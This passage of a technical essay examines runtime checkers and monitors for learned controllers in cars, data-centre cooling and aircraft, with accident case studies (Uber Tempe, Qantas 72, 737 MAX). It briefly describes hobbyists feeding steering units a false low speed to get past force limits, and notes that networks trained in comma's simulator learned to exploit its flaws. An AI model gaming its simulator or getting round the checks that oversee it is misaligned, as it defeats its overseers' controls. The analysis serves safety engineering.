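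The old steering limits were weaker at high speed. Sideways acceleration equals curvature times speed squared, so the permitted change per message could add 0.005 m/s² at 5 m/s but 0.09 m/s² at 30 m/s. The June 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.9.9*, describe new limits for Tesla cars that keep the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk the same at all speeds. comma planned to move Ford, Toyota and Nissan models with similar steering to the same scheme.

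Limits that depend on speed need a correct speed reading, so on Ford cars the panda compares two speed readings. A car's power steering often has a parking mode that allows much more force at walking pace. Some hobbyists have obtained that force at higher speeds by sending the steering unit a false low speed. The unit's limit still works as designed, but it uses the wrong speed. When comma's engineers tried sending a false speed in a Prius on a closed airstrip, one of them thought the car was going to flip.

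### Is doing nothing safe?

comma's safety case has two main requirements: the driver can take back control immediately, and the car never changes course too quickly for the driver to react. For the second, *Safety*, a page of the openpilot documentation, cites limits from two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Under the sideways limits, it takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 metre off its line.

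A steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² would produce that result. Moller and colleagues cite a benchmark of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds for a human driver's response. After 0.7 seconds at 2.5 m/s², the car has moved 0.6 metres sideways and is drifting at 1.7 m/s. If the driver then steers back at 3 m/s², the car drifts another half metre before it stops moving sideways. The car in the earlier lane example had 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so even this quick driver would cross the line by about 25 centimetres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the car is 2.8 metres off course before the driver starts to steer back.

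The limit therefore gives an attentive driver a good chance of preventing a crash, but it does not keep the car in its lane. *Safety* calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". openpilot monitors the driver with a camera and gives an alert if they are distracted.

According to the blog post, "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Functional safety means protection from dangerous malfunctions. The claim is true of the panda's limits, which apply equally whatever the network outputs. But comma can extend the claim to the whole car only by treating a badly chosen path as a quality fault for the driver to correct. If the network steers gently towards a concrete barrier, every command may be within the panda's limits, and by this definition nothing unsafe happens until the driver fails to respond. Driver monitoring also runs outside the panda, so the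 safety of the whole system depends on more than that microcontroller.

The post also states that in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". In a bend, this holds only if the driver responds within about a second. A car that takes a bend of 200 metres radius at 20 m/s needs 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If steering assistance stopped and the wheels straightened at once, the car would cross the lane line in about 0.9 seconds. In its early rules for adding new car models, comma recognised this danger and required that drivers have at least one second to react to a loss of steering in a turn.

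### Keeping the checker unchanged

Separating the network from the panda lets comma replace the network without replacing the checker. *openpilot 0.11* introduced a driving model trained entirely in a simulator, which was itself a neural network that generated both the video and the plans. The panda's checks were still comparisons with thresholds, which programmers can test just above and just below each limit instead of trying every value.

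comma also tests the tests. In mutation testing, a program makes small deliberate changes to code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and confirms that at least one test then fails. If none does, the tests would also miss the same mistake by a programmer. Version 0.11 brought this procedure down from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. The *opendbc* documentation adds that the safety tests must execute every line of the safety code. These methods are good evidence that the panda blocks a request for 2.1 m/s² of acceleration when the limit is 2. They can't establish that 2 is the right limit for a wet street.

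Anyone may copy and modify openpilot, so an owner could weaken the checker. comma forbids modified versions from relaxing driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. A version that changes the safety code must pass the full set of safety tests and cannot use the openpilot trademark. If a version breaks the rules, comma bans the people using it from its servers, but the ban does not stop the car from driving.

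### Waymo's validation layer

A robotaxi has no driver to correct a bad path, so its checker has to determine whether the whole manoeuvre is safe, and the car must have an alternative ready.

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes how the cars choose a path.

1. One part of a large model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes from camera images, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead.
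2. A third part, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. It also generates signals for checking those trajectories.
3. A separate validation layer on board verifies the trajectories.

The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road, in addition to the numbers passed between its networks, and the validation layer can test these descriptions. For example, if the description places a parked van 20 metres ahead, a program can calculate whether the planned trajectory passes through it. Jackson and colleagues objected that a single network that turns images into steering angles provides no such evidence.

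Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the checker in more detail, as an "independent" and "AI-based" layer that monitors every proposed trajectory. The layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to test each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Neither post explains whether the layer then selects another trajectory, changes the rejected one or stops the car.

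Traffic laws have exceptions, which is a plausible reason to use learning in a checker. A simple rule might forbid crossing a solid centre line, but a car may have to cross it to pass a broken-down lorry or because a police officer directs it to. A checker that cannot interpret the scene would block the car in both cases. A learned checker may recognise these exceptions, but it may also detect one where there is none, so its decisions are less certain than those of a fixed limit.

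The validation layer is a separate component, but the word "independent" also needs some qualification, because according to the 2025 post the same decoder produces both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. How much the layer shares with the model it checks matters more than whether the two run as separate programs. If the decoder misses a cyclist, the trajectory may go through the cyclist and the validation signals may omit the cyclist too. A layer that also examined raw lidar data could still catch the error.

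Waymo also uses a monitor called the Critic, which is separate from the car's immediate decisions. It is a set of models that examine driving in simulation and on the road for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable behaviour. Engineers use its findings to produce better examples and retrain the driving model. Waymo warns that without a good critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they could share the same mistakes. Retraining on the Critic's findings would then leave those mistakes in place, like the drifts in the earlier example.

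### NVIDIA's second driving system

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software to carmakers, proposes a different source for the alternative plan in a brochure for Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles (NVIDIA, 2025). An end-to-end model, trained as one system, turns sensor data into a proposed driving plan. A modular stack, with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, runs beside it. Safety guardrails then send the car's controls either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan".

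This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the fallback is a complete driving system instead of a simple controller. When full braking would be dangerous, the fallback can keep driving round a bend or pull over. However, it must recognise pedestrians and predict traffic, which makes it far too complicated for the kind of proof that covers the braking limit.

The two systems can also disagree because the modular stack is wrong. Suppose the end-to-end model steers round a plastic sheet blowing across the road, but the modular stack classifies the sheet as a wall and predicts a collision. The guardrails would replace a good plan with hard braking. If the modular stack fails to detect a fallen cable that the end-to-end model has detected, the guardrails might reject the detour as an unnecessary departure from the lane. A less capable checker will reject more good plans as the primary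 controller gets better at handling unusual scenes.

NVIDIA's more recent *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". Most of the figures the company has published for Halos measure effort, such as 22,000 safety monitors in the platform and 2 million integration tests a day. The inspection body TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its DriveOS 6.0 operating system to ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of car electronics. That certification is evidence that the operating system will run a checker reliably, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans the checker would reject.

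### The case for a single end-to-end model

Some developers put more trust in the driving model itself. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* identifies Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Supporters expect such systems to reason more like people and to expand to new roads faster.

Their argument has some support from the companies that use checkers. Waymo abandoned its many small, specialised early models because they became impossible to maintain, and now prefers a few large ones that learn from data what is relevant, without "brittle human priors". comma replaced its hand-written planner with a trained one, and found that networks trained in its hand-written simulator learned to exploit the simulator's flaws. Every rule in a checker is also a human assumption, and a rule that is wrong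 for some street will block good driving there, however well the network has learned. A developer might reasonably spend the same effort improving the network instead, especially if most of the checker's interventions are false alarms.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. Axios points out that Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument, because strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest record and make newer rivals meet stricter requirements.

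Engineers can train a controller end to end and still check its output, as they do in openpilot. The dispute is mostly about how much information about the surroundings a checker should use. A limit on sideways acceleration needs only the speed and the command, so it works with any network. A collision test needs the positions of objects, which an end-to-end network may never represent in a form that another program can read. Waymo and NVIDIA add the components needed to supply those positions, while a company that leaves out these components has to rely on the network to avoid collisions.

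### Cooling in Google's data centres

A checker has much more time in a cooling plant than in a car. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let neural networks control the cooling of several data centres. Two years earlier, a similar system had only made recommendations, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort.

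The cloud system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. The checks come at three points.

1. The system estimates how confident it is in each possible action, and discards those with low confidence.
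2. It tests the best remaining actions against a list of constraints that the data-centre operators wrote.
3. The control system at the data centre tests the instructions again, against its own constraints, before carrying them out.

Discarding uncertain actions is particularly useful when a controller searches for the action with the best predicted result. Suppose it can choose among 500 familiar settings and 500 unfamiliar ones, all of which would actually use 100 kilowatts. Its predictions have random errors, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt for familiar settings and 5 for unfamiliar ones. The lowest of 500 random values is typically about 3 standard deviations below the mean, so the best familiar setting would appear to use about 97 kilowatts and the best unfamiliar one about 85. The controller would choose the unfamiliar setting, which would save nothing. Google's system had billions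 of possible actions, so a search through all of them would find even larger errors.

If the system assigns high confidence to a wrong action, the two lists of constraints can still stop it if the action breaks a constraint on either list. The last check runs on site, so it still applies if the cloud system sends a faulty instruction or a message arrives corrupted.

If the system violates a safety constraint, control moves automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to prevent sudden changes. The data centre can then run on the industry's earlier rules, which operators can also switch to at any time. This is a much better fallback than a robotaxi has, because the old rules had kept the servers cool for years, although they use more energy.

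Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of about 30% after some months, up from 12% when autonomous control began, relative to cooling efficiency before the system took over. This saving was measured with the controller and the checks operating together, and it does not show how often either list of constraints blocked an action. The constraints probably reduced the savings, since Google confined the system to a narrow range of operation and expected larger savings once it widened that range.

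The system also learned to take advantage of winter weather by producing colder water than normal, which surprised the operators and saved energy. A history check might have rejected this improvement because the operators had not run the plant that way before, whereas a hard limit on water temperature would allow it as long as the water stayed above the limit.

In later trials that Luo and colleagues described in 2022, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind applied reinforcement learning to cooling at two other facilities and cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. These results are evidence that the approach works outside Google's own buildings, but they do not show that any particular check prevented an accident.

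### Learned controllers in flight

Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a false alarm can push one aircraft towards another. Engineers who test learned controllers in flight therefore use several layers of protection. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned such layers for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person.

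| Layer | What triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | The network's command would lead towards a collision or out of the permitted area | Makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe |
| Safety trips | The aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions | Turn off both the network and the filter, and restore the aircraft's normal controls |
| Safety pilot | The pilot's own judgement | Takes control by hand |

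The test aircraft would be either a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft fly. Both are restricted to a smaller range than they can physically fly, which gives the pilot room to recover after a trip. The filter would use barrier functions.

The planned tests would take place only in daylight and good weather, within set altitudes and away from other traffic. The lead aircraft could at first be simulated, with the wingman receiving its position by radio as if it were real, so that a mistake by the network or filter would not bring the wingman close to another aircraft.

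Hobbs and colleagues also looked for ways a correctly working component could cause an accident. They used a method called STPA, which examines each command for four dangers: giving it in the wrong situation, failing to give it when it is needed, giving it too early or too late, and applying it for too long or too short a time. An avoidance turn can go wrong in all four ways. For example, a turn that prevents a collision but continues for too long could take the wingman out of the permitted area, where the second constraint would force it to turn back. An evaluation that recorded only whether the checker raised an alarm would miss this problem.

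An earlier Air Force project, Have Raider, tested a conventional autonomous controller for the same manoeuvre. The aircraft's automatic system for avoiding other aircraft ran in shadow mode, meaning it only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot was responsible for preventing collisions. Shadow mode can reveal needless alarms without letting them affect the flight.

Learned controllers have since flown the X-62A, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The US Air Force reported that the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it concerns only the last layer of protection, the pilots. The controllers might have flown well, or the limits that act before the pilots might have corrected the controllers many times.

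The clearest successes in service come from a checker for human pilots, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that US Air Force F-16s have carried since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. These cases are strong evidence because investigators can examine whether each aircraft would have hit the ground without the intervention. They do not show what fraction of failures such a system would catch in learned controllers, which may fail in ways that pilots do not.

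### Estimating the checker's share of a safety record

The strongest published results for road vehicles measure the performance of the whole car. Waymo reports that over more than 100 million miles without a driver, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. Very different combinations of controller and checker could produce the same record, as the table shows for an invented fleet with 10 crashes in 100 million miles.

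| Dangerous controller failures | Coverage | Crashes from failures the checker did not stop | Crashes caused by false alarms | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 80% | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Crash totals alone cannot distinguish these four fleets. The checker is useless in the first row and prevents 9,990 crashes in the third. In the last row, it stops four of the controller's five dangerous failures but causes nine crashes by braking when it should not, so the fleet would be safer without it.

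If a company retrains the controller and coverage falls from 99.9% to 99%, the third fleet would go from 10 crashes to 100, while the first would be unaffected. A regulator who knew only the crash total could not tell which fleet needed closer supervision.

The descriptions from comma, Waymo, NVIDIA and Google contain no rates of interventions, misses or false alarms. Companies could estimate these without turning off the checker on public roads. Suppose a robotaxi fleet records every trajectory its checker rejects, and engineers simulate the car following each one. If 40 of 500 rejected trajectories end in a collision, the other 460 were false alarms. If the fleet's crashes and near misses reveal 10 more dangerous trajectories that the checker passed, it detected 40 of the 50 known cases, or 80%. Coverage would be below 80% if the fallback failed to prevent harm in some of the 40. The count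 would also miss any dangerous trajectory that the checker passed without a noticeable incident.

Such a simulation has to let other traffic react. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars do not respond to the simulated car. A van that braked because the robotaxi stopped would still brake in the replay, even if the simulated robotaxi drove on. Waymo's simulator lets other road users respond, and the company runs tens of billions of simulated miles, so it could produce such an estimate. The estimate would still depend on how well the simulator predicts those responses. It would be more convincing if the simulator did not share a foundation model with the driving system whose rejected plans it was judging.

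## Accident investigations: checkers that were missing, switched off or badly designed

Accident investigations can reconstruct what a checker did to within a fraction of a second, a level of detail that crash totals lack. But investigators mostly see cases where protection failed, so their reports give no coverage figure. A report may show that one extra check would have prevented an accident, but not how many needless interventions that check would have caused elsewhere.

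Some of the best-documented cases involve no machine learning. The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 and the automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX were conventional software. Uber's test car probably used learned models to recognise objects, although the official report mentions machine learning only as a general feature of self-driving development. In each case, the rules meant to protect people were ordinary ones, such as thresholds, time delays and comparisons between sensors. Engineers build output checkers for learned controllers from the same kinds of rules.

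### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

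| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
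| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Before the warning, the car slowed slightly for a right turn on its route, not in response to the pedestrian.

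The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never identified her as crossing. Each time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that bicycles would travel along their lane. It also predicted crossing only for pedestrians near a crosswalk, although test operators met people crossing elsewhere. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than 5 metres sideways between the first detection and her entering the car's lane. A check that compared an object's successive positions, whatever its label, could have exposed that movement.

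### The one-second delay

Uber's software had a special procedure for emergencies, defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or with a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³.

1. For one second, the software suppressed braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded.
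2. If the hazard remained and braking within the two limits could now prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the car sounded a warning and slowed down gently. It did not brake hard to soften the impact.

Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and needless manoeuvres. But an emergency was defined as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and after another second of approach the car would normally need to brake even harder. The second step could therefore help only if the obstacle had moved or the alarm had been partly wrong. In Tempe, the car reached the third step 0.2 seconds before impact.

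The delay was only part of the problem. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. The table estimates how fast the car would have been going at that point if it had started braking at once.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
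| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h |
| Full braking on that road, about 9 m/s² | The car stops just short |

Removing the delay but keeping the limits on braking and jerk would have cut the impact speed by only 7 km/h. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. The jerk limit, which seems to concern comfort, would therefore have reduced the car's slowing more than the braking limit. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

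A distance check of the kind proved correct for braking would not have needed to classify the object. The object was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, about 28 metres away, and with full braking the car could have stopped in about 21 metres. But such a checker also brakes for harmless objects, which Uber's delay was meant to prevent.

### The disabled Volvo system

The car came with factory-installed forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

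Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

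These are good reasons to think the disabled checker would have saved her life. However, the 17 out of 20 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked at constant speed in a straight line. Volvo also designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h), and the car was travelling slightly faster when the simulated braking began.

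After the crash, Uber found a way to keep the Volvo system on. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h on a loop about 1.6 kilometres long, so the result does not show how many false alarms the car would have raised at 72 km/h.

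Uber also replayed the crash with newer software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is only weak evidence that the software would stop for other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew about this scenario when they revised it.

### The operator as the last check

Uber's design left true emergencies to the operator. She had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision had contributed.

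An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, so the human fallback could have worked that night. But the investigators cite research consistently showing that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from cameras in the cars, which could have revealed the problem, since Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

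The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. A checker that depends on a person has to raise its alarm while that person can still act, which means accepting more false alarms. Uber instead kept the alarm silent for the first second of an emergency.

### Braking for nothing

Uber's concern about needless braking was reasonable. In 2022 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened investigations into complaints that some Tesla and Honda cars had braked hard with nothing in front of them, and in 2024 it moved the Honda case to a more detailed engineering analysis. Complaints can show that drivers experience the problem, but not how often it happens per kilometre. They also don't show how many collisions the same braking systems prevent, because drivers have little reason to write to a regulator when automatic braking saves them.

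Uber's record is hard to interpret. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking by the test cars could explain this, but so could inattentive drivers behind cars that braked correctly. The NTSB does not break down the 25 by cause.

The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how long the braking lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² for no reason, with another car 20 metres behind it. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard.

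| Length of the needless braking | Result |
|---|---|
| One second, then steady speed | The gap shrinks from 20 metres to 9.5 |
| Until the car stops | The second car hits the first with a speed difference of about 38 km/h |

This suggests that, instead of delaying as Uber's car did, a car could start braking at once and release the brakes if the hazard proves false within a second. Passengers would feel a jolt, and a driver following at less than about 10 metres might still hit the car, but braking would not start a second late in a real emergency. This works only if the checker can detect a false alarm that quickly. In Tempe, the system had been changing its classification for four seconds without settling on the correct one.

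### Qantas Flight 72

A needless intervention can hurt people even without a collision. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The flight computers had commanded the dive to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The A330 had three units that supplied this angle, and the flight computers compared their values 25 times a second. If one unit's value differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For shorter errors, they used a form of history check, holding an earlier value until the disturbance had passed.

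The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how two false readings defeated this check. The example uses values from a simulation that reproduced the first dive.

1. In normal operation, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. The true angle was 2.3 degrees.
2. Unit 1 briefly sent a false value of 50.6 degrees. The computers detected the difference and held the earlier value of 2.3 degrees for 1.2 seconds.
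3. The false value lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject unit 1 permanently.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers took a new average. For that one sample, they neither compared the units with each other nor limited how fast the value could change.
5. A second spike of 50.6 degrees happened to be present at that moment. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, which the computers accepted.
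6. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall and together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction.

The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but for nearly two seconds the protection overrode the command. The aircraft fell 690 feet before returning to its altitude. The sudden movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, further spikes caused a second, milder dive. At least 110 passengers and 9 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

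Averaging the two units made the false value more dangerous in one respect. If the computers had calculated an angle above 30 degrees, they would have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two protective functions, and the dive would have been gentler. The raw spike of 50.6 degrees was far above that threshold, but its average with a correct reading was below it. A range check should therefore test each reading before the software combines them.

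### Why nobody noticed the gap

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to correct another fault. On a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side of an A340 were temporarily wrong in the same way, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. The new design solved that problem. Engineers judged that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so they required a fresh reading after that.

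The safety analysts had foreseen a false dive that the crew could not counteract. They thought this would require two units to fail at the same time, and calculated the chance of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour. They had not considered repeated spikes from a single unit.

Redundant computers gave no protection either. The aircraft had five flight control computers, and separate teams wrote the software for the two channels in each. But each pair of channels followed the same specification, so the primary computers shared the flaw. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two channels includes this kind of mistake in C, the term for faults common to both.

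The filter had otherwise worked well, blocking nearly all the spikes on the same flight. In 2006 the same unit had sent false data for about half an hour on another flight without affecting the aircraft's path. The dive was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification rules for an event of this severity. Ordinary testing would almost certainly not have found the fault by luck.

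The ATSB lists several checks that would have prevented the dive or weakened it.

| Check | How it would have helped | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast each reading can change | A jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees would reach the computers only gradually | Slower response to a real, sudden change |
| Range check on each reading | 50.6 degrees is implausible in steady cruise | May reject a true reading in an extreme upset |
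| Comparison with the aircraft's pitch | An aircraft flying level cannot have such a large angle of attack | More software, and dependence on another sensor |

The investigators caution that every such feature takes computing time, adds complexity and may introduce new faults, so designers include one only when they can identify a need. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have been enough, but the investigators doubt that anyone would have written it without already knowing about the problem. Nearly 20 years later, they could not establish exactly why the original reviews had missed the problem.

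They do identify a test that would probably have worked without such foresight, which is to try every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially during changes between modes. That takes a lot of work for a whole flight control system but is practical for a small checker. Any checker that holds the last good command has the same kind of transition when it starts accepting commands again, and the first new command needs at least as much scrutiny as the ones before it.

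Airbus removed the hold from the new software. The computers now also check for oscillating readings and reject the unit that produces them for the rest of the flight. Separately, the maker of the sensor units tried adding checks on their outgoing data, but some versions slowed the unit's most time-critical tasks, so the maker had to choose a more limited one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had an automatic function, called MCAS, that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS was involved in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. On each flight, a single faulty sensor triggered it, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The two crashes killed 346 people, according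 to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

During development, Boeing raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, according to a news report on the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). A false activation could then move the stabiliser about four times as far as in the first version, in which pilots could easily have corrected it.

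The limit also applied to each activation separately. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this correction allowed the software to act again. The software should have waited until the measured angle had fallen below the threshold. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots and MCAS moved the stabiliser in opposite directions 24 times before the pilots lost control.

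Small shortfalls add up under such a design. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots take back 2.3. One round leaves an error of 0.2 degrees, which is harmless, but 24 rounds leave 4.8 degrees. A learned controller that may change a valve or a steering angle by a small amount at each step can build up a large error in the same way. Its checker therefore has to limit the total change as well as the size of each step, without resetting that total whenever somebody corrects the machine.

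Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have prevented the sequence. There was one on each side of the nose, and MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the two readings differed by 21 degrees shortly after take-off (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019), a gap that any reasonable threshold would have detected. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

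Boeing relied on the pilots to catch a false activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes the assumption, based on FAA guidance, that they would respond within three seconds. According to the congressional report that Aviation Week quotes, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". That result should have led Boeing to reconsider the design. Boeing employees who knew of it did not tell the FAA.

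In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS works only if both sensors agree, and it switches off if they do not. A fault in either sensor now disables the function, so it is unavailable about twice as often as it would be with one sensor that always reported its own faults. This is a minor drawback because, as Leeham News points out, pilots do not need MCAS to fly the aircraft. A driverless car could not switch off its steering in a bend, so it would need a third sensor to settle the disagreement or a fallback that is safe whichever sensor is right.

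Investigators also criticised Lion Air's maintenance, the pilots and the company that had supplied the faulty sensor. No one can know in hindsight whether a different crew would have recovered the aircraft. Both accidents began with one bad sensor, so they provide no evidence of how often two sensors would go wrong together and agree on a false angle.

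## What engineers report and what standards require

Interviews and safety standards provide some evidence of how engineers choose checks for ordinary products, while accident reports show only how particular checks failed. Interviews and standards record what experienced people think works. This is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate, but these opinions influence what companies build and what regulators accept.

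### Interviews with five software architects

Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects in October 2020, for about two hours each. The architects had worked with machine learning in industry for 5 to 20 years, mostly in media, banking, telecommunications and consulting, and they drew on many projects. All worked for Finnish companies with international operations. The researchers asked about the architects' own experience before showing them a list of designs that included the three kinds of output checker.

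The architects found hard limits useful when a business or safety rule fixes the acceptable range. For example, executives might refuse to approve an automatic pricing system without minimum and maximum prices. But they warned against using many limits, because a limit may rest on a wrong assumption and a model with too many limits can only give the answers its designers expected. A narrow limit on water temperature would have blocked the savings that Google's cooling system achieved in winter.

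The architects preferred watching the whole distribution of outputs to judging single ones. If a bank's model normally approves half of all loan applications, no single approval looks wrong, but the chance that it approves any given 20 in a row is about one in a million. The architects thought teams should compare recent outputs with the usual pattern more often, because developers are too easily satisfied once the outputs have matched expectations. A team may be unable to do this if the model runs on customers' devices.

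The architects were interested in monitor models and suggested that one could attach a warning to uncertain outputs, but they were concerned about the extra work. A team would have to validate the monitor as well as the main model, and might have to break the main model on purpose to get examples of errors for training the monitor. A monitor trained only on successful runs doesn't need those examples, but the team would still have to validate it.

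The architects also said that customers often know too little about machine learning to ask for fault tolerance, and that some are put off if a supplier raises it early in a project.

Five interviews can show which ideas experienced architects have, but not how common those ideas are. Even if the five had been a random sample and had all agreed on something, the share of all architects who agree could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The researchers instead chose them through existing contacts. The best evidence of a common practice is that all five brought up monitoring the distribution of a model's inputs, which was not on the researchers' list.

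Only one of the five listed the car industry among their fields, and most of the examples came from business software. A loan system can wait for a day's data before anyone acts, and a media site whose recommendation model fails can show its most popular items instead. A car in a bend can't wait that long and has no comparable fallback. The advice on hard limits therefore applies more directly to physical machines than the advice on distributions does.

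### Standards and their status

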